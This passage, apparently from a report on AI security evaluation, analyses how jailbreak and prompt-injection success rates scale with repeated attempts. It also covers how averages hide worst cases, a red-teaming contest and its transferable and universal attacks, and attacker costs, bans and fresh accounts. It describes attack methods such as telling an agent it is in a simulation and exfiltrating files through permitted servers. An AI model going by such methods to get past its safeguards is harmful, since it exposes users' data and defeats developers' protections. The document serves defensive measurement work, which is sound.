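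When α = 1, the exact expression reduces to β / (β + *N*). If β is 19, the average success rate across goals is 5% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has still not achieved 19/119 of the goals, or 16%. If every goal had a success rate of exactly 5%, only 0.6% would remain unachieved.

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the failure rate to about a third of its original value when α is 0.5, but only to 63% when α is 0.2. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but under their own formula it makes the risk grow slowly.

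To make a forecast, they run *n* attempts at each goal, estimate α from the number of successes on each, and extend the measured rate:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose the attack has succeeded on 60% of the goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The failure rate at 1,000 attempts should be 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, so the forecast success rate is about 84%.

They tested this with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts at each of 159 goals, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The naive method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, had an average error of 12.04 points.

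The naive method fails because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. If the true success rate for a goal is 0.3% per attempt, there is about a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000. In one of the 12 combinations, the attack achieved 92.6% of the goals within 1,000 attempts. The naive forecast was 77.2%, and the Beta forecast was 89.4%.

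The method can also work in reverse, estimating how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of the goals on Llama, and it needed 484. In another case, they predicted 382 and the actual number was 320.

Even when they started from only 50 attempts per goal, their average error for ASR@1000 was 2.3 points. These are good results, but they extend the measured range only twentyfold, and both models were fairly weak. Nine of the 12 forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were too low, which matters if the tendency to underestimate grows with the number of attempts. The fitted α also applies only to one attack, model, judge and list of requests. Hughes and colleagues found that combining their random changes with another technique cut the attempts needed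 to succeed on 74% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274, which a forecast based on the simpler attack would not have predicted.

### The hardest goals

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. A power law has a constant exponent, but on small open models the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

Biroli's explanation also starts from goals that differ in difficulty but assumes a different distribution. Each goal has a barrier *E*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *e*^(−*E*). The barriers roughly follow a normal distribution across goals, so the success rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution. After *N* attempts, the goals the attacker has not yet achieved are roughly those with a barrier above log *N*.

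For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. By that rough cut-off, attacks would still have failed on 45% of the goals after 100 attempts, 8% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase in attempts cuts the failure rate by a factor of about six and the second by a factor of about 25, whereas under a power law the two factors would be equal.

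The disagreement is therefore about how many extremely hard goals there are:

| Assumption about the hardest goals | Failure rate as attempts increase |
|---|---|
| None: all goals are equally hard | Falls exponentially |
| Some can never fall | Levels off above zero |
| Success rates follow a Beta distribution | Each tenfold increase cuts it by the same factor |
| Success rates follow a log-normal distribution | Each tenfold increase cuts it by a larger factor than the last |

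It's hard to tell these apart with a small test. If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, the rule of three gives a range of zero to about 3% for its success rate. All such goals look the same in the data, but the distribution of their success rates within that range largely determines what happens over the next 10,000 attempts.

The figures for Opus 4.5 can produce quite different forecasts for 1,000 attempts. If attackers can never achieve 37% of the goals, the success rate will still be 63%. If the failure rate instead follows a power law through the figures for ten and 100 attempts, the success rate will rise to about 79%. The 4.7% success rate for a single attempt fits the first assumption better. A Beta distribution that matches the rates for one and 100 attempts predicts about 28% for ten, whereas Gray Swan measured 33.6%. But the attacks came from a pool, so these results may only mean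 that the pool had run out of useful attacks for some goals.

Biroli tested the two distributions by fitting them to 100 random variations of each request, with 300 responses to each variation, and predicting the failure rate for up to 10,000 variations with one response each. The log-normal forecasts therefore relied on a large sample of 30,000 responses per request. On two Qwen models, they were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only once the failure rate had dropped below 0.1%. By then the ASR is above 99.9% under either distribution, so few decisions would depend on the difference.

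The comparison matters more for well-defended systems, where attackers still haven't achieved many of their goals after thousands of attempts. Biroli tested no such system. The five models had between three and nine billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which only someone with the model's weights can do. A smaller check with random changes to the text gave results of the same form.

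A test has a finite number of goals, so after enough attempts only the hardest is likely to remain unachieved. From then on, the failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for any single goal. Halder and colleagues had reported a switch from a power law to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this switch to the number of goals in the test and shows that it comes later when there are more goals.

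An unreliable judge can also make hard goals look easier than they are, because its false positives build up over thousands of attempts. In a blind check of Biroli's data on one model, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's verdicts that a response was harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The log-normal forecasts were still more accurate under the stricter judge, so false positives probably don't explain the whole result. But under that judge, up to 43 of the 400 goals were never achieved in 10,000 attempts, and the data can't show whether those goals are very hard or impossible.

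A tester who needs a figure for 1,000 attempts can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the extra attempts only on goals that haven't been reached yet, since the others already count as successes. If 60 of 159 goals remain unreached after 100 attempts each, continuing only those to 1,000 takes 54,000 more attempts instead of 143,100.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Suppose attack A works half the time on 30% of the goals and never on the rest, while attack B works 5% of the time on every goal. With one attempt, A has a success rate of 15% and B has 5%. By the seventh attempt, B is slightly ahead, at just over 30%, and its success rate keeps rising with more attempts, while A's can't exceed 30%.

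Feng and colleagues found that, with a single attempt on GPT-4.1 mini, the random text changes from Hughes and colleagues did worse than ADV-LLM, in which a trained model writes text to add to the request. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 they reached 92.6% of the goals, compared with 75.2%. A developer who ranked threats by ASR@1 would have worked on ADV-LLM first, even if attackers could try 15 or more times and the random changes were therefore the greater threat.

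Defences can also change rank as the number of attempts grows. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. SAGE, which tells the model to judge the request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Roughly 20 of the 10,000 attempts got past SAGE, and 440 got past the classifier. Yet the attacker reached 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against the classifier.

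A difference of two goals could easily be chance. SAGE let through one twentieth as many attempts as the classifier, which would normally suggest a much stronger defence, but those attempts were spread over many goals, whereas the ones that got past the classifier were concentrated on a few.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to randomness in the defence. With SAGE, the model judges whether a request is safe in the same random process that produces its answer, so it judges again each time the attacker resends the request. A classifier with fixed settings always gives the same result for the same input. The researchers recommend separating the safety judgment from the answer, though they didn't measure how much a separate check would cost or how many harmless requests it would block.

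Biroli's model implies a similar reversal between AI models. If two AI models have the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more between goals is weaker against a few attempts, because some of its barriers are low. But it is stronger against very many attempts, because a few of its barriers are extremely high.

### One success or ten out of ten

ASR@k counts a goal as reached if any of *k* attempts works. Some researchers instead use *k* for a stricter rule that requires all *k* trials to succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. With a *p* of 50% and ten trials, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%, while the chance of ten successes is 0.1%.

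The any-success rule suits an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can recognise it. When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had already worked, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful. At that rate, sending such a prompt ten times would give an attacker about an 89% chance of getting at least one more harmful answer, but the all-success rule would almost never count those ten trials as a success.

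The any-success rule also counts a goal as reached when the best of many attempts produces only a weak result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an attack reached 67 of 100 goals within 100 attempts, but 24 when they counted only answers with specific, usable detail.

The all-success rule is more useful for checking whether a reported success was a fluke. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if an AI judge classified it as harmful in each of *k* separate evaluations. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

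When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, the decline disappeared, so the lower rates came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts, not from the model becoming harder to attack. In their figures, *k* is the number of verdicts, and a larger *k* lowers the rate, whereas in ASR@k a larger *k* can only raise it.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated. Their evidence supports this for rates that depend on a single verdict from a judge whose verdicts vary between runs, although some of the tests used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. Requiring ten verdicts to agree can also be too strict. If a judge correctly labels a genuine success 95% of the time and its errors are independent, this rule will count about 40% of genuine successes as failures. Removing the judge's randomness makes its verdicts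 repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

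## Average rates and worst cases

Most published attack success rates are averages over many attacks, some of which work far better than others. Attackers can succeed more often than the average by dropping the attacks that fail and reusing the one that works.

### Average, highest observed and worst-case rates

Suppose testers try ten attacks on the email assistant, 1,000 times each. Nine succeed 1% of the time, and the tenth succeeds 30% of the time. The average ASR per attempt is (9 × 1% + 30%) / 10, or 3.9%, and the highest observed ASR is 30%. The worst-case ASR is the highest success rate that any attack within the threat model could reach, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

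The true rates always come in the same order:

average over the tested attacks ≤ highest rate among the tested attacks ≤ worst-case rate

The average success rate across a set of tested attacks can't exceed the rate of the most successful one. The highest rate among all possible attacks is at least as high as the highest rate in the test, because the tested attacks are only some of the possible ones.

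The highest observed rate is a lower bound on the worst case. If a developer claims that no attack on its assistant works more than 5% of the time, one attack that works 30% of the time refutes the claim. A million failed attacks would not prove it, because the next one might work. Testers could try every attack only if the attacker had very few options, such as 20 buttons to press, but a 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^470 possible versions.

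A measured rate can exceed the true rate by chance. Suppose 100 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and testers try each one ten times. There is about a 69% chance that at least one attack will succeed three or more times, and so appear to work at least 30% of the time. Before relying on the highest rate, testers should run that attack again and count only the new results.

### A lower average from a weaker defence

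An average can even rank two defences in the wrong order. Here are two invented defences facing two attacks:

| | Attack X | Attack Y | Average when 95% of the set is X | Attacker who picks the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1% | 60% | 3.95% | 60% |
| Defence B | 10% | 12% | 10.1% | 12% |

The averages come from weighting each attack by its share of the set:

- A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%
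- B: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 12% = 10.1%

A looks more than twice as good as B, but an attacker who knows both attacks will use Y and succeed five times as often against A as against B. Even without knowing in advance which attack is better, an attacker who makes one independent attempt with each has a 60.4% chance of getting past A at least once, compared with 20.8% for B.

A has the lower average only if X makes up more than about 84% of the set. Testers could easily build such a set by accident, for example if X is an old trick with hundreds of published variants and Y is new. But A is the better choice if Y is so obscure that no attacker ever finds it, because A then lets through a tenth as many attacks as B.

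A ranking of two systems holds under every weighting of the attacks only when one system does at least as well as the other against every attack. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. Reweighting those tests would therefore not make Opus 5 look much better than Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so adding that kind of attack could still change the order.

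### Coding, desktop and browser

Anthropic's system cards give separate rates for different kinds of work. This table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded with extended reasoning on. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in the browser.

| Model | Safeguards | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 0% | 78.6% | 2.1% |
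| Opus 4.6 | On | 0% | 57.1% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 57.5% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 37.5% | 57.1% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5 | Off | 32.5% | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5 | On | 10.0% | 7.1% | 0% |

For Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the percentages correspond to 11 of 14 computer-use scenarios and 8 of 389 browser scenarios. Pooling them would give 19 of 403, or 4.7%, which is low mainly because the browser test had more scenarios. That figure would badly mislead someone who wants an agent to operate a desktop.

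Opus 4.6's 0% attack success rate in coding may have had more to do with the attacker than with the setting. In February, VentureBeat reasonably concluded from the Opus 4.6 figures that the strongest setting was "narrow and constrained" and the weakest "broad and autonomous". When Anthropic later tested Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's automated attacker at first found no successful coding attacks on the latest Claude models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older models, including Opus 4.6. The new attacker succeeded in 57.5% of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.8, slightly more than in computer use. Anthropic did not publish a new coding figure for Opus 4.6.

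The computer-use results for Opus 4.6 show the lower-bound problem within a single system card. Anthropic reports that, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, the original attacker never succeeded in 200 attempts per scenario. The stronger attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against the same model. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the first could not have known how much higher the worst case was.

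Stronger attacks seem to have raised the attack success rate in the browser too. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of later Anthropic tests, gives Opus 4.6 a rate of 80.41% without safeguards, compared with 2.1% of scenarios in February. The number of scenarios also changed between the tests, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole increase.

Safeguards help much more in some settings than in others. On Opus 4.8, they cut the share of browser scenarios with at least one successful attack from 62.8% to 3.9%. In computer use, they reduced the attack success rate per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. The additional scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which is probably chance. Still, there is no sign that the safeguards protected any additional computer-use scenarios from a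 persistent attacker.

Two models can also rank differently in different settings. Without safeguards, attacks broke one of the 14 computer-use scenarios on Opus 4.7 and seven on Opus 4.8, but in the browser Opus 4.7 did worse, at 78.3% against 62.8% for Opus 4.8. Part of the browser difference may be because professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on the other models.

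Buyers can make such comparisons only if developers publish attack success rates for each setting. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no such rates, and Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models.

### One message or a conversation

Jailbreak tests often send a model one message and judge the reply, whereas a real user can keep talking. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared the two on 15 closed models for Cisco, a company that sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and also analysed 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. Eight of the 15 models had rates that differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two tests. These are some of the results:

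| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe in the single-message test, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Opus 4.5. Attacks in conversation succeeded least often on Nova 2 Lite out of all 15 models, though it was one of the weaker models against single messages.

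An attacker in a conversation can stop after one message, so for the same goals, the worst-case success rate can't be lower in conversations than for single messages. Nova 2 Lite's lower rate in conversations (7.89%, against 34% for single messages) therefore suggests that Cisco's conversational attacks were poorly suited to this model or had harder goals. Conley and Chang instead interpret the result as a weakness to single messages that does not carry over to conversations. Taking the higher of each model's two rates gives a better lower bound on the worst case, and on that measure Nova 2 Lite (34%) does much worse than Opus 4.5 (11%).

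Averaging over models also hides differences. Conley and Chang sorted the conversational attacks into five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, the strategies' success rates ranged only from about 20% to 30%, but within every strategy the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Even within one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, switching on reasoning cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%.

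Cisco chose many of the prompts because they were known to succeed often, so its rates don't estimate how frequently real users get harmful answers. Conley and Chang acknowledge this and recommend that developers publish the attack success rate for each strategy whenever they release a model.

An AI system can respond badly in long conversations even without an attacker. In tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.30% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations, give or take 14 points. With the standing instructions from Anthropic's own chat product, the conversation figure rose to 94%. The two tests are scored differently, so conversation length may not explain all of the difference between their results.

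### A contest with 464 attackers

Public competitions let testers search for strong attacks that a small team might miss. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped to analyse the results of the contest behind the Gray Swan benchmark from the previous section, and discusses the contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*.

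The 464 entrants competed for $40,000. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task for a user, and the entrant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read next, such as an email or a code comment. The entrant could see the whole conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide what had happened by giving the user a normal-looking final reply. A program usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each entrant so that people wouldn't all attack the same famous ones.

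Entrants broke every model. Their attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, 4.8% on Kimi K2 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even on Opus 4.5, at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least one worked in all 37. Entrants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, which suggests that they had not come close to running out of attacks.

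Success rates also varied by setting. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. Opus 4.5, however, had a higher rate in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in computer use was 16.2%, nearly double its overall average.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

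After the contest, the researchers ran each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could handle it. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable model from Alibaba, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5.

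Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. The evidence fits this explanation, but entrants could also adapt a method that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample, especially if some are variations of each other.

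The results include a real case like the example with attacks X and Y. The full set of 2,679 attacks had a success rate of 2.5% on Opus 4.5, or about 67 successes. Only 44 of the attacks (1.6%) were designed for Opus 4.5. Attacks designed for the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when rerun on the same model, so those 44 must have produced at least 22 of the 67 successes. The success rate was therefore at least 50% for the attacks designed for Opus 4.5 and at most about 1.7% for the rest. If the set had included fewer attacks designed for weak models, the overall success rate on Opus 4.5 would have been much higher.

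The attacks behind Anthropic's 0% for Opus 5 in the browser, measured with auto mode on, appear to be ones that red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.8 card describes a test with the same number of scenarios and the same results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Opus 4.7 was far more vulnerable to these attacks than Opus 5, so they may transfer badly to stronger models. Rehberger's attack on auto mode in Claude Code, described earlier, was built for Opus 5 and worked in most runs. These are reasons for caution about The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which treated the 0% as a possible solution to the problem.

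### Universal attacks

A universal attack works on many goals with only small changes, such as replacing the sentence that names the harmful action. An average ASR can hide such an attack almost completely. Suppose testers try 1,000 attack templates on 100 goals. If 999 templates each work on one goal and the last works on 90, the average ASR is about 1.1%, but anyone with the last template can achieve 90% of the goals.

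Dziemian and colleagues looked for such attacks by grouping successful texts with very similar wording. The largest group had 63 texts, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One entrant submitted all 63, telling the agent in each that it was inside a simulation. They made up less than 1% of the 8,648 successful attacks in the contest.

The 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. The researchers also found the group by searching through successes, so its size doesn't show how often the same text failed. But one person with one idea still got results across half the contest, and an average over all entrants doesn't show that.

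### Arguments for reporting averages

An average is less sensitive to luck than a worst-case measure. In the computer-use test with 14 scenarios, a single extra success can raise the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds by 7.1 percentage points. In the contest, the average for tool use had a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, though that is probably too narrow because entrants reused their own attacks. The models' ranking by average stayed largely the same during the contest, and Claude models remained the most robust when the researchers reran the selected attacks.

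The highest observed rate also depends on how hard the testers looked, so buyers who compared only the highest rates would reward companies that tested less. An average over a shared fixed set avoids this problem.

Averages can also better reflect ordinary use. If 95% of the attacks on a deployed system are X, defence A's average of 3.95% is a good forecast of the share that will succeed next week. The forecast fails once attackers learn about Y. The forecast also requires weights from real traffic, which neither Cisco's prompts nor the contest entries provide.

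Tests that give attackers generous conditions can make an average rate look like a worst case. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an "upper bound" on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation or know which tools the agent has. Anthropic similarly describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. The same entrants would probably succeed less often with less information, so the rates may be higher than those in everyday use. But they are not an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could do. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 includes thousands of failed attempts by people of varying skill, while some of the attacks they found worked at least half the time when repeated.

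The highest rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker can get through, even though it is only a lower bound. One successful injection may be enough to leak a file, and the attacker can post the text that worked on a public page where any agent might read it. New contests can raise the lower bound by finding stronger attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the Gray Swan competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Each round makes the test more current, but a model's score from one round is hard to compare with another model's score from the next.

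### Upper bounds by design

An upper bound on ASR requires an argument that covers every attack, including those nobody has tried. Suppose the developers of the email assistant remove its ability to send or forward messages. Even an attacker who fully controls the model then can't make it email the file to anyone, so the worst-case ASR for that goal is zero. The developers can establish this without running any attacks, but they need to check that the permission is gone and that no later update restores it.

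Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because the same attacks worked on so many models. Besides limiting what an agent can do, developers can keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Earlier sections described examples, including agents that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text.

The guarantee covers only the action the developers removed. One contest scenario used a fake marketing email to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. An assistant that can't send email could still do this, and the user might miss the deadline.

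The attacker may also find another route to the same goal. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that can work with a user's files, the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal those files with a hidden instruction. Cowork restricted the agent's outside connections but, VentureBeat reports, allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, and the attack sent the files out through those.

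Removing a permission also makes the agent less useful. Many people want an email assistant so that it can reply for them. Developers can instead limit the damage a successful attack can do. If a shopping agent's bank card has a $50 daily limit, an attacker can't spend more than that in a day, even if every attack succeeds. Asking the user to approve each payment doesn't guarantee a limit, because the user may approve a harmful payment, especially if the agent's explanation sounds normal.

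This approach works better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. The harm in a prompt injection usually comes from an action the system takes, and developers can sometimes remove its ability to take that action. A jailbreak usually produces forbidden text, and developers can't remove a chatbot's ability to write text without making it useless.

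## What attackers do after release, and what it costs them

A worst-case rate is the success rate of the best attack anyone could make. Whether someone makes that attack depends on what attackers can learn about the system after its release, what they could gain, and how much money and effort each try takes.

### The defender moves first

A developer has to choose safeguards before attackers choose their attacks. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) describes the market version, in which a leading firm announces a strategy that it can't undo and a competitor then picks its best response. In the security version described in *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), the defender commits to patrols and checkpoints, and the attacker then chooses a target.

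Suppose a museum has two doors and one guard. A thief can take $9,000 through door A or $3,000 through door B, but gets nothing if the guard is there. If the guard always stands at A, the thief uses B and takes $3,000. If the guard tosses a coin each night, the thief uses A and takes $4,500 on average. The museum's best plan is to guard A on 75% of nights, chosen at random, because the thief then does no better at one door than at the other:

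- Door A: 25% × $9,000 = $2,250
- Door B: 75% × $3,000 = $2,250

The thief can learn the plan by watching for a few months, but still won't know where the guard will be tonight.

Under this plan, a thief gets in 25% of the time at door A and 75% of the time at door B. Testers who tried only door A would report 25%, which would underestimate the success of a thief who prefers door B. Both rates would change if the museum changed its plan. An attack success rate measured before release has the same limits, because it comes from one version of the safeguards and one choice of attacks.

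A defender may not know how closely attackers are watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that in many security games this doesn't matter, because the best plan against an attacker who has studied the defence is also a good one against an attacker who hasn't. But that result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets, as someone with a working prompt injection often can.

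Attackers of AI systems usually learn about the defence from its responses. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that in practice a follower tends to see the leader's individual actions, not the whole strategy. Each chatbot reply similarly shows an attacker how the safeguards handled one input. But a careful developer follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes that the design will leak too.

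AI systems differ from the museum in two ways. First, a failed attacker can often try again seconds later. Random patrols work partly because a thief who meets the guard may go to prison. If the thief could try the door again, the randomness would help him, just as it helped attackers who got a fresh safety judgment each time they sent the same request to the SAGE defence. Second, the developer can change the safeguards after seeing the attacks, so the contest continues after release.

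Attackers can also choose which system to attack. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model can look for another that will help. This applies mainly to jailbreaks, because an attacker can get forbidden instructions from any capable model. Someone who wants to steal a particular company's files has to attack the agent that company uses.

Because attackers can go elsewhere, better safeguards can raise the ASR in a developer's own logs. Suppose a chatbot receives 900 casual attacks a week, of which 2% succeed, and 100 skilled ones, of which 30% succeed. That makes 48 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 4.8%. The developer then strengthens the safeguards, and the casual attackers leave. The 100 skilled attacks continue, but only 20% of them now succeed. The ASR rises from 4.8% to 20%, although the number of successes falls from 48 to 20 a week.

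### Cost to first success

The cost to first success is often more useful than the success rate. It measures the attempts, money, hours of skilled work or accounts an attacker needs to reach a goal once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. At a *p* of 1% and five cents per attempt, that is 100 attempts costing $5, which may concern a developer who was comfortable with a 1% success rate.

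When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the number of attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on luck. Half of all attackers would succeed within 69 attempts, and about one in ten within 11. If 100 people each made a single attempt, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeded. Once a successful attacker posts the method online, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it.

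Timm and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated this cost in dollars. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most of the forbidden requests in a subject. Besides the 1,000 random combinations described earlier, they tried 500 combinations that one experienced red-teamer had put together:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
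|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of the expert's combinations was about 26 times as likely to work as a random one. The expert hadn't tuned them to any particular model, so an attacker who did might do better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, therefore says the dollar figures assume a low-effort attacker. For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24.

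The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how much time experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first model, and over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on the second. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so reporting only whether testers succeeded would not have shown this improvement.

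The two times measure slightly different things, because the expert applied an already public vulnerability in the ten-minute case but had to invent a new attack in the seven-hour case. If somebody published the new attack, using it might take minutes as well, until the developer blocked it. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop something similar.

The time also varies a lot between developers and subjects. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI put it at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found it much easier to get past the same model's safeguards on other requests. Safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, failed quickly because users can easily remove the refusals and switch off any separate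 filters.

AISI's later tests concern cyberattacks. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reports. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's system card as reported by the security company Penligent. These times are similar to the seven hours for biological misuse, but they don't show that progress has stopped, because the subjects differ.

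The GPT-5.6 results also show how much the cost of an attack depends on the search method. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. Some of AISI's experts needed only hours to find one, which would cost far less at most rates of pay. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported before Timm and colleagues tested the model. The $14,000 is a minimum only for someone who searches at random through the collection of techniques that Timm and colleagues used.

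### Bans and fresh accounts

So far, failure has cost the attacker nothing except time and a few cents. A developer that bans suspicious accounts can make it more expensive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability *p*.
- It fails and the developer bans the account, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*.
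- It fails but the attacker keeps the account, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and is back where they started.

If *W* is the chance of succeeding before a ban, then *W* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*W*. Solving for *W* gives:

*W* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With a *p* of 1% and a *d* of 5%, *W* is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed, so bans greatly reduce the chance of success for an attacker with one account. But the chance that 20 fresh accounts all fail is 0.832^20, or about 3%, so an attacker with 20 accounts succeeds about 97% of the time.

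For a realistic *p*, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers rarely publish anything like *d*, so the values here are invented:

| *p* | *d* | Success with one account | Success with 20 accounts | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
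| 1.4% | 5% | 22% | 99% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 97% | 6 |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 33% | 51 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 33% | 51 |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of *p* to *d*, so catching ten times as many failures protects the system about as well as making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. A test that reports only the ASR leaves out *d*, one of the two quantities that determine the result.

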